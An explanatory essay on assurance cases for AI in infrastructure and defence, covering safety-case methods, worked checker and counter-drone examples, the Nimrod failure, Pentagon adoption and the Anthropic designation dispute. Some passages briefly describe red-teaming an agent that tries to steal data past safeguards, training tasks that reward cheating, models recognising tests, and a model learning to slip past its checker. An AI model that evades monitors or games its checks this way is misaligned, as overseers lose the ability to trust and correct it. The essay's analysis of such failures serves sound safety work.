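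## How would an assurance case for an AI system be built?

A water company in that position could set out its reasoning as an assurance case. It would start with a claim, such as that the model will let a reservoir overflow no more than once in 50 years. The evidence might be a year of test results, and in the argument the company would explain why those results support the claim. If the test year was dry, the company would also have to address the doubt about whether the results apply to a wet one. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a *defeater* because it would break a step in the argument if it proved right.

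Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, splitting the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI case for going straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence. Without an argument connecting the two, a reader can't tell why the tests would have revealed such a risk.

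Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the armed forces followed in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator justifies its own way of meeting it. This suits new technology because nobody has to write detailed rules first, but the regulator has to judge each argument on its merits. Engineers should start the case when design begins and update it until they retire the system.

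They also have to decide what the case covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how they draw a *system boundary* around the things the designer controls. If the water company leaves its level sensors outside the boundary, the effects of a stuck sensor may go unexamined. If it includes the weather, the company becomes responsible for risks it can't control. Long adds that engineers usually consider harm from intended use in stated conditions and leave out deliberate misuse.

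### Methods for learned models

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a widely used method for assuring learned components. Developers first define the component's job and turn the whole system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. For example, "The train must stop before an obstacle" might become "detect 99.9 per cent of obstacles wider than half a metre at 800 metres". They then justify the data, record the training, verify the model on separate data and check it again after installation. AMLAS has a template argument for each stage, but developers still have to justify the 99.9 per cent figure and find a way to show that the model meets it. The method mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so it is a poor fit for language-model agents.

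UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, requires developers to write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes. They must also track measurements that would show when an assumption in the case no longer holds. The standard does not set a pass mark for safety performance. Its lists make it harder to forget a hazard, though a hurried team could tick off the items without thinking them through.

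*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed four kinds of argument that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can make: the model cannot do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The developer can also give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it. Anthropic published sketches of such cases, but warned that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

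The argument from inability gets weaker as models improve, so developers now rely more on safeguards. In 2025, researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute sketched an assurance case for an agent that might try to steal its developer's data. A red team modifies the agent to steal data in a test environment, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The developer must also show that the red team made full use of the agent's abilities, that the safeguards work as well in service as in the test, and that its forecast errs on the side of caution.

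#### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

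The guidelines include removing training tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether a model recognises tests, and attacking the developer's own test environments to find gaps. Developers should also keep agents' records where nobody can alter them and use a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported that several senior managers could each veto a run, and that the managers in charge of it would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

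The guidelines cover only training, so an army or a grid company could use the resulting documents as background on a model but would still need its own case for deploying it. The guidelines do partly address a criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who argue that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they found nothing wrong with it before release. Passengers trust an aircraft mainly because engineers reduced its risks throughout design, and only in small part because it completed a test flight without crashing.

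Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure would end up approving dangerous models on weak grounds. This objection is strong when the case depends on how the model itself will behave, but much weaker when something else can check each output before anyone acts on it, as in a control room.

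### A switching adviser for a control room

Suppose a transmission company installs a model that recommends which circuit breakers to open or close to move power away from overloaded lines. A power-flow program checks each recommendation, and an operator makes the final decision. A switching action is unsafe if losing one more line afterwards would overload others. The figures in this example are illustrative.

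The company's main claim is that the model will cause no more than 0.01 unsafe actions a year, or one a century. It has to justify that target, for example by deciding to tolerate one serious blackout from this cause in 1,000 years and estimating that one unsafe action in ten would lead to a blackout. This step is easy to leave out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000, and lists among its open defeaters that this number has not been derived.

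The model makes 2,000 recommendations a year, and 1 per cent of them are unsafe. The checker misses 1 per cent of those 20, and the operator misses 30 per cent of the ones that the checker lets through. The expected number of unsafe actions a year is then

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.06

That is about one every 17 years, or six times the target. If the operator always defers to the model, the last factor becomes 1 and the result rises to 0.2, or one every five years.

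People's vigilance varies widely, so the company decides to meet its target without relying on the operator. The checker must then let through no more than 0.01 unsafe recommendations a year out of 20, a miss rate of at most 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The checker would have to catch all of about 6,000 unsafe test cases to show this with 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure bound. A plan that allowed one miss would need about 9,500 cases.

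The model would take 300 years to produce 6,000 unsafe recommendations. Engineers can create them faster by designing bad switching plans for past states of the grid and confirming with a slower, more detailed simulation that each plan is unsafe. Invented mistakes may be more obvious than the model's own, so the test should also include every unsafe recommendation the model has made.

The figure of 20 a year is also uncertain. If the model ran alongside the staff for a year and made 20 unsafe recommendations, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that the long-run average is below about 29 a year. At that rate, the checker would need about 8,700 test cases. But 95 per cent confidence in each of two claims may give only 90 per cent confidence that both are true. To be 95 per cent confident in both together, the company could require 97.5 per cent confidence in each, which takes about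 11,400 cases.

The table sets out the claims that the company needs, apart from its choice of target.

| Claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most 20 unsafe recommendations a year | A year of running alongside the staff | The year had no severe storm |
| The checker misses at most one in 2,000 of them | About 6,000 unsafe test cases without a miss | The model's real mistakes are harder to spot than the test cases |
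| Every recommendation goes through the checker | Design records and attempts to get round it | Staff switch the checker off after too many false alarms |
| The model and the checker do not share wrong data | Comparison with separate measurements | Both use one record of which lines are in service |
| The grid stays within the conditions tested | Alarms for unusual loads, weather and layouts | A new power station changes the flows but triggers no alarm |

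False alarms could easily defeat the third claim. If the checker wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the 1,980 safe recommendations, it raises 99 false alarms a year, and only about one block in six is justified. Operators under pressure may then start to ignore the checker.

### Why multiplying the rates can mislead

The multiplication works only if each safeguard performs as well on the cases that reach it as it did in its own tests. Suppose the operator caught 70 per cent of unsafe recommendations during training, when most were obvious. The ones that get past the checker are probably subtler. If the operator catches only 20 per cent of those, the expected number of unsafe actions rises from 0.06 to 0.16 a year.

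A shared cause of failure can do far more damage. Suppose one of the 20 unsafe recommendations each year arises because a database shows a line in service when a repair crew has disconnected it. The checker and the operator's screen use the same database, so this recommendation always gets through. The other 19 lead to 0.057 unsafe actions a year, so the total is about 1.06, nearly 18 times the original estimate. A better checker would hardly reduce that total, and the 6,000 test cases would not reveal the problem if engineers built them all from correct data.

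To meet its target, the company would have to make such undetected data errors extremely rare. It could compare measurements from both ends of each line, or have staff telephone the substation before unusual switching. These checks take time, but they use information that the database does not supply.

Training can also create a dependence between model and checker. A supplier might train the model by penalising every recommendation that the checker blocks. The model would then make fewer unsafe recommendations, but the checker would miss a larger share of them. If unsafe recommendations fell from 20 a year to two while the checker's miss rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent, 0.2 a year would still reach the operator.

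### What changes for a counter-drone classifier

Suppose a gun defending a military base uses a model to decide whether a small flying object is a hostile drone. Unlike the grid company's model, this classifier faces an enemy who will adapt to it. Suppose the classifier missed 1 per cent of hostile drones in tests. If the enemy finds a bird-like flight pattern that the classifier misses 90 per cent of the time, and uses it for half its drones, the classifier will miss more than 45 per cent overall. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally made separate cases for safety and security, but this classifier would need one case covering both.

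The conditions in which the classifier must work also keep changing. An army may not learn of a new type of drone until one attacks, whereas a grid company usually knows about a new power line years ahead. The army could limit its claim to five known types of drone and one kind of radar, and give it an expiry date. But if the enemy changes its designs every month and testing takes six weeks, the case will be out of date before anyone approves it. The army would then have to test faster or openly accept weaker evidence.

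When the checker blocks a switching action, staff usually have time to find another, but the gun, like Patriot, has no safe response to doubt. Let q be the probability that the object is hostile, D the harm if a hostile drone gets through, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Assuming that the gun hits what it fires at, firing does less expected harm when

qD > (1 − q)F, so q > F/(F + D)

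If the object might be a friendly helicopter and F is ten times D, the gun should fire only when q is above 91 per cent. The threshold falls to 9 per cent if the only friendly objects nearby are cheap drones and F is a tenth of D. The army's case therefore has to state who sets these weights and how they change during a battle. It also has to include evidence that the model's confidence matches the true probability, because the two did not match in the Air Force's target-recognition program.

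A more realistic main claim might be that the base suffers less harm with the classifier than with its gunners alone. The army could test both setups in the same exercise, with a red team flying the drones. This claim is easier to support than an absolute failure rate, but the exercise would show only that the classifier did better against that red team.

### The evidence package

In both examples, whoever approves the system would need the same seven kinds of evidence, though their contents differ.

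| Item | Control-room adviser | Counter-drone classifier | What the supplier must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Grid layouts, loads and weather | Drone types, sensors, terrain and an expiry date | A statement of the model's known limits |
| Data record | Past grid states and how staff judged the right action | Recordings of drones, birds and aircraft, and who labelled them | The origin and contents of the training data |
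| Test results with confidence bounds | The model's unsafe rate and the checker's miss rate | Error rates for each type of drone and friendly aircraft | Enough access to run the model many times |
| Red-team results | Attempts to feed in false readings or bypass the checker | Attempts to disguise drones or provoke fire at friendly aircraft | The parameters, for the strongest attacks |
| Monitoring plan | Counts of blocked actions and a sample of approved ones | A review of each engagement and each missed drone | Logs |
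| Fallback | Staff plan the switching with conventional tools | Gunners use radar and cameras without the model | A way to disconnect the model |
| Rules for re-approval | Limits on changes to the model, checker and grid data | Limits on changes to the model, sensors and enemy drones | Notice of every change, and continued use of the old version |

Vendors of closed models may withhold the training data, the parameters or the old version. The grid company can tolerate some secrecy because its assurance case relies mainly on a checker it owns. The company can measure how often the model is wrong without knowing how it was trained. The army has no simple checker for its classifier, so missing data records and weaker red-team tests leave a gap that other evidence may not fill.

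Outside assessors could sometimes examine what a vendor will not show its customers. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the independent organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can get partly trained versions of models, source code and training data where their work needs them, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. A grid company could cite such a report, but the assessments cover training and OpenAI's own use of its models, so they would not replace tests on the company's grid.

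#### Re-approval after an update

Before approving an update, an official needs to know exactly what is running, what has changed and how the change affects risk. DARPA wants researchers to find ways to answer these questions, including when other AI agents wrote some of the code or produced some of the training data. One method is cryptographic signing, which lets a buyer confirm that the installed files are the ones that testers examined.

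The grid company could base its rules on the claims in its case. If the supplier changes only the layout of the operator's screen, the company repeats the tests with operators. If the supplier retrains the model, engineers run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 stored situations. If the two give the same recommendation in 1,850 of them, engineers need to study only the 150 that differ, because they have already judged the rest. They should also add new situations, because a supplier that knows the stored ones could train the model to do well on them. The evidence about the checker remains useful unless the new model makes different kinds of mistakes.

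Changes in service should also trigger a review, even if the software is unchanged. At the expected rate, the checker would block fewer than two unsafe recommendations a month. Six or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 11 years, so the company could suspend the model whenever the count reaches six. If the true rate tripled, this rule would usually detect it within a few months. Engineers would still have to examine a sample of approved recommendations, because the count excludes unsafe ones that the checker misses.

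The army could use similar rules, but it would need a review when the enemy fields a new drone as well as when it adopts a new model. It could keep the previous version ready so that commanders can return to it if an update performs badly, but this wouldn't help if the old version can't recognise the new drone.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013). The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

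The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it came from when the fleet was younger. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed failings that included neglect of ageing, too little input from operators, and audits that looked only at process. He described the result as a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

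Safety cases are prone to this kind of failure because the people writing them set out to show that a system is safe. They tend to look for evidence that supports the claim and to accept it too easily, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. A grid company that has already paid for a model might see a quiet year of trials as proof that it works, when the year had no storms. A long safety case can hide such gaps in the evidence. The inquiry recommended succinct cases with little documentation, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of pages that Anthropic expects.

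The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any form of regulation. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Nimrod inquiry itself concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The inquiry proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety, but the ministry rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

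Independent review is the usual remedy for confirmation bias, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave held partly responsible. Reviewers need time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse approval. They should also run some of their own tests. For the grid company, an outside engineer could choose 500 of the unsafe test cases without telling the team that built the checker.

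The people who write a case can also list defeaters themselves and record how they dealt with each one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can fill such a list with superficial doubts that make the case look stronger. The grid company might list a power cut in the control room, dismiss it because there is a backup generator, and never mention the shared database. The paper recommends that the writers record why they included or dismissed each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how serious it could be. Reviewers can then question a dismissal, but they still have to look for doubts missing from the list. The company could also test its reviewers by giving them a list that omits the shared database and seeing whether they notice.

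## Does adoption in practice wait for assurance?

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy leaves little time for an assurance case. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The department should have the most advanced new models within 30 days of their public release, and a board can waive rules that no statute requires. In June, President Trump told the Pentagon to get such models to troops and intelligence analysts faster.

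This is strong evidence that decision-makers will adopt AI without proof that failures are rare. It also links adoption to the release of more capable models rather than to new evidence about how they fail.

Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. A team that tried 100 independent, realistic cases a day on a model that summarises documents would finish 3,000 by the deadline. If the model made no mistakes, that would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The same method would not work for missile attacks, because a team could not collect 3,000 real cases in a month.

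### The case for speed

Delay can also kill people. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American units urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years.

Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save five lives a month, and testers want another six months with it. Over that time, 30 people would die whom the gun would have saved. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the extra tests would find a fault that would otherwise bring down a helicopter with 15 people on board, the tests would save 1.5 lives on average. The army should therefore field the gun now and keep testing it in service.

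Militaries also need time to learn how to use new equipment. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then had crashes linked to pilot error and needed several more months before it could fly the jets consistently. A force that starts learning only when a war begins may learn too late. One respondent to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected the military that learns fastest to do best, "even if the AI itself is slightly worse".

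The calculation for the gun is different in peacetime. If nobody is attacking the base, six more months of testing mean more spending and less practice, but no deaths. Haste has also led to failures. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before finishing its tests, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. Hegseth's comparison of the two risks covers every use of AI, but it is most convincing where delay does real harm and failures show up soon enough for somebody to correct them.

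### AI in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran is the clearest case of armed forces using AI widely without public evidence of its reliability. American forces used Maven, with Claude running inside it, in a campaign of more than 13,000 strikes. Claude was also reportedly used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though Steckler notes that its exact role is unclear.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published error rates for Maven while using the system in Iran. Maven did worse than soldiers in figures Bloomberg reported in 2024, yet the Pentagon kept expanding its use. Commanders apparently valued its speed enough to accept the errors, perhaps because a person formally approves each strike.

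The Pentagon had some grounds for confidence in Maven and Claude. It had been developing Maven since 2017 and began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Staff therefore had experience with both, and there may be classified test results. But experience and results that outsiders cannot check fall short of assurance.

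The Pentagon's decision to go ahead without such evidence does not show that the evidence was unnecessary. If AI errors had sent one strike in 500 to the wrong building, the campaign would have included 26 such strikes. Investigators might take years to identify them, and longer to work out whether the software, an old map or a tired analyst caused each one. The Army was pleased with Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 war with Iraq, but the friendly-fire shootdowns came 12 years later.

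### The Anthropic dispute

American forces were using Claude while the Pentagon was trying to exclude its maker, Anthropic, from defence work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* traces the dispute to the Pentagon's demand for access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two such uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

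Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February 2026 that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, and said the company had offered to help the department make the models more reliable. A supplier therefore withheld a capable product from one use because it did not consider the product reliable enough, as the argument about assurance would predict. The company's objection to mass surveillance was different, because a perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance more effective.

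Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind those actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

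#### The department's answer

The department also cited reliability, but its concern was that Claude would refuse an order. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two pieces of evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

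In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on. That concern is reasonable, because a commander who plans an attack around a tool needs to know beforehand whether it will work, whatever might stop it.

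The evidence for the concern was thin, however. A few refusals aren't enough to estimate a rate, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved them. The department could have measured the risk. If Claude answered 299 independent, realistic requests without an improper refusal, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of improper refusals was below 1 in 100. A contract that let the department keep the tested version would have prevented an update from making that result outdated.

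#### The courts

Anthropic challenged the designations under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Lin set one aside as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority read the second law as not requiring a supplier to have bad intentions. They found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after delivery.

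The appeals court asked whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, a much lower standard than showing that Claude was likely to fail. It also gave weight to the war when it refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI during a conflict.

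As of late November, the designation under the second law still stood. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the official reasons an after-the-fact justification. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

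Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two uses at the centre of the dispute. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his remarks and cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

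Better test results might have resolved the worry about refusals, but they probably would not have settled the whole dispute, because the two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a model. Anthropic's doubts also did not keep advanced AI out of the Pentagon. Steckler notes that OpenAI and Google signed contracts without the safeguards Anthropic had demanded. When several suppliers offer similar models, a cautious supplier limits the use of its own model far more than it limits overall adoption.

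### Carnegie's eight barriers

In his August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler sets out eight barriers to adopting AI in the military. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, the defence industry and universities. His case study is autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest uses of AI to adopt.

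The examples in the table are his. The last column considers whether stronger evidence about the AI would lower the barrier.

| Barrier | Example | Would better evidence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Reasoning models on small drones take too long to decide | No, the drones need better models, chips and batteries |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent years treating drones as aids to helicopter pilots | A little, if it changed officers' minds |
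| Bureaucratic processes | A programme to field thousands of drones split one purchase between two offices | Hardly |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Hardly |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | No |
| Testing and evaluation | A missile defence system took 16 years from contract to fielding | Yes, if testers could gather it faster |
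| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on how to use them | Partly, but crews also need training |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Partly, if commanders then delegated more |

Steckler calls integration "possibly the most challenging" of the eight, because it means changing doctrine, training and habits in thousands of units. He expects a major war to quickly remove most political and bureaucratic resistance, but shortages of parts and the hardest technical problems would remain.

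Even the THAAD missile defence system, the example of slow testing, partly counts against the argument that a lack of assurance holds back adoption. THAAD failed its tests for years, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. Testing took so long because the system did not work, so more evidence would not have brought it into service sooner.

Cheap weapons can reach combat quickly. SpektreWorks, a company that may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. By contrast, Replicator, which split its purchase between two offices, had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Two officials who worked on it mainly blamed bureaucracy.

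Steckler usefully identifies the barriers but does not count how many projects each one stopped, and two officials' view of their own programme is limited evidence. Factories and batteries also matter much less for software than for drones. Still, only one of his eight barriers is directly about evidence, and he considers another one harder.

### Ukraine as a natural experiment

Ukraine changed its approval rules during the war, which allows a rough test of the argument. Before the full-scale invasion in 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years on average. Steckler reports that it can now take as little as two weeks. If slow approval had been the main obstacle to autonomy, autonomous drones should have spread once approval became faster.

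Ukraine adopted some AI very quickly. One company sells a $300 guidance module that lets a drone keep flying towards a target its pilot has chosen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs nearly seven drones to get one to its target without the AI, but fewer than one and a half with it. If a drone costs $700, the cost of getting one to its target falls from about $4,700 to $1,300, including the module. With a benefit that large and visible, few commanders would wait for a certificate. The figures come from wartime reports rather than a controlled trial, so some of the improvement may be due to better crews or easier targets. They also measure only whether drones reached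 their targets, and Steckler says the strikes themselves remain imprecise.

Full autonomy has not followed. According to Steckler, every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more. Many units avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the person in control. In January 2026 the head of the company that makes the $300 module called claims about drone swarms "overstated".

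Steckler's explanation is that people still outperform the available autonomous systems. If so, reliability itself is the obstacle, and more testing would only have confirmed that a human pilot was the better choice.

The experiment is far from clean, because war also brought money, cheap Chinese parts and a much greater willingness to take risks. Ukraine also kept gathering evidence, but its units moved much of the testing to the front, where a soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." At around 9,000 drones a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would appear nearly every day if all the drones shared it, though somebody would still have to notice it.

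### Trust as the user's decision

In that soldier's view, the people who use a system should judge whether to trust it. Steckler comes close to this, concluding that trust among troops and senior leaders will determine whether they use AI. Users know the terrain, the enemy and the alternatives better than an official in Washington does, and their lives often depend on judging correctly.

A defence official told Steckler about a US Navy captain who put off installing an AI-based software update in 2024, while the captain's warship was operating during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces. The captain was unsure about using the AI in combat. The decision makes sense, since a crew under missile attack has a lot to lose from unfamiliar software and may gain little from it before the deployment ends.

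This is the study's best example of doubt holding back a system that was ready to install. But it is one second-hand story, and Steckler attributes the captain's doubt to a lack of doctrine and training. A test report might have reassured the captain, but it might also have gone unread if nobody on board could explain it, and two weeks of practice in port might have helped more.

Users are good judges of faults they see often. But even 200 uses without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent, which is far too weak for a weapon that might hit a friendly aircraft. The pilot of that aircraft and the civilians near a target also have no say in whether the crew trusts its equipment. Patriot crews trusted their equipment in 2003, when it shot down friendly aircraft.

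### What practitioners say

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did their survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

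IST asked an open-ended question about what would most help or hinder the military's integration of AI. Respondents most often mentioned staff who understand AI, and the shortage of them. Many pointed to data that the services keep in separate systems, and slow procurement came up in roughly a quarter of the answers about constraints. IST concludes that the binding constraints are human and institutional rather than technological.

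Other evidence supports the answer about data. Steckler quotes an Army project manager who said in 2024 that the service's data were scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official who said warships keep only a tiny fraction of the data they record.

Reliability came up mainly in answers to a separate question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Some respondents called language models highly unreliable, and others said the government had no independent way to test them. IST never asked people to rank reliability against skills, data, cost, security and old equipment, so the survey cannot show which matters most. The categories also overlap. A shortage of skills can weaken assurance, because an agency without AI specialists cannot judge a supplier's test results.

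The sample has limits too. IST recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals from other respondents, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. More than half worked on technology or technology policy, and fewer than half of those with government experience had served in the Department of Defense. Commanders and procurement officers might give different reasons.

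Fifty-six per cent of respondents would prohibit AI from killing without human authorisation. Some of them may doubt that the technology works, but others object on principle, and no test result would change their minds. Adoption of fully autonomous weapons could therefore stay low even if engineers solved the assurance problem.

The survey offers little evidence about infrastructure, because only 16 per cent of respondents named cybersecurity, including infrastructure protection, as a main field. There seems to be no comparable public survey in which operators of grids, railways or waterworks rank assurance against other obstacles. In a good one, operators would describe the last AI project they abandoned and explain why. They may rate reliability "very important" in general even if they dropped their own project because an old controller couldn't supply the data.

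### How the answer changes with the use

Organisations adopt AI for office work without waiting for assurance. Errors in this work usually do little harm and staff can often correct them, so organisations can learn from use, and the 30-day target is most reasonable here.

Poor data and a lack of trained staff probably hold back more decision-support projects than weak assurance does. An analyst or control-room operator can check many outputs against other sources, and can see within days whether a forecast was right. Still, the warship captain's decision shows that doubt can stop a particular installation.

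The record suggests that the Pentagon bypassed assurance for AI that proposes targets for approval, or at least any assurance that outsiders can check. American rules made this easier because they are less strict for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons. Infrastructure operators have been more cautious about comparable AI recommendations, such as switching plans, but they can also check them with conventional software.

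In closed-loop control, whether adoption waits for assurance depends on how much harm a failure would do. Ukrainian units let AI steer a cheap drone through its last seconds of flight after very little testing, because a miss mostly wastes the drone. A learned model that controls a reactor's cooling or an airliner's flight path would need evidence that regulators do not yet know how to obtain, so the case that assurance is the binding constraint is strongest for such systems. Even there, old equipment and small savings may rule out many projects before they reach a regulator.

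Armed forces already let machines such as Patriot engage missiles by themselves. But for drones that hunt vehicles or soldiers on a crowded battlefield, Ukraine's experience suggests that performance is still the first obstacle. A lack of assurance could become the limiting factor once such drones outperform pilots in ordinary fighting. If commanders then kept the pilots because nobody could show how often the drones would attack the wrong people, that would be much better evidence that gaps in assurance hold back adoption than anything in the record so far.
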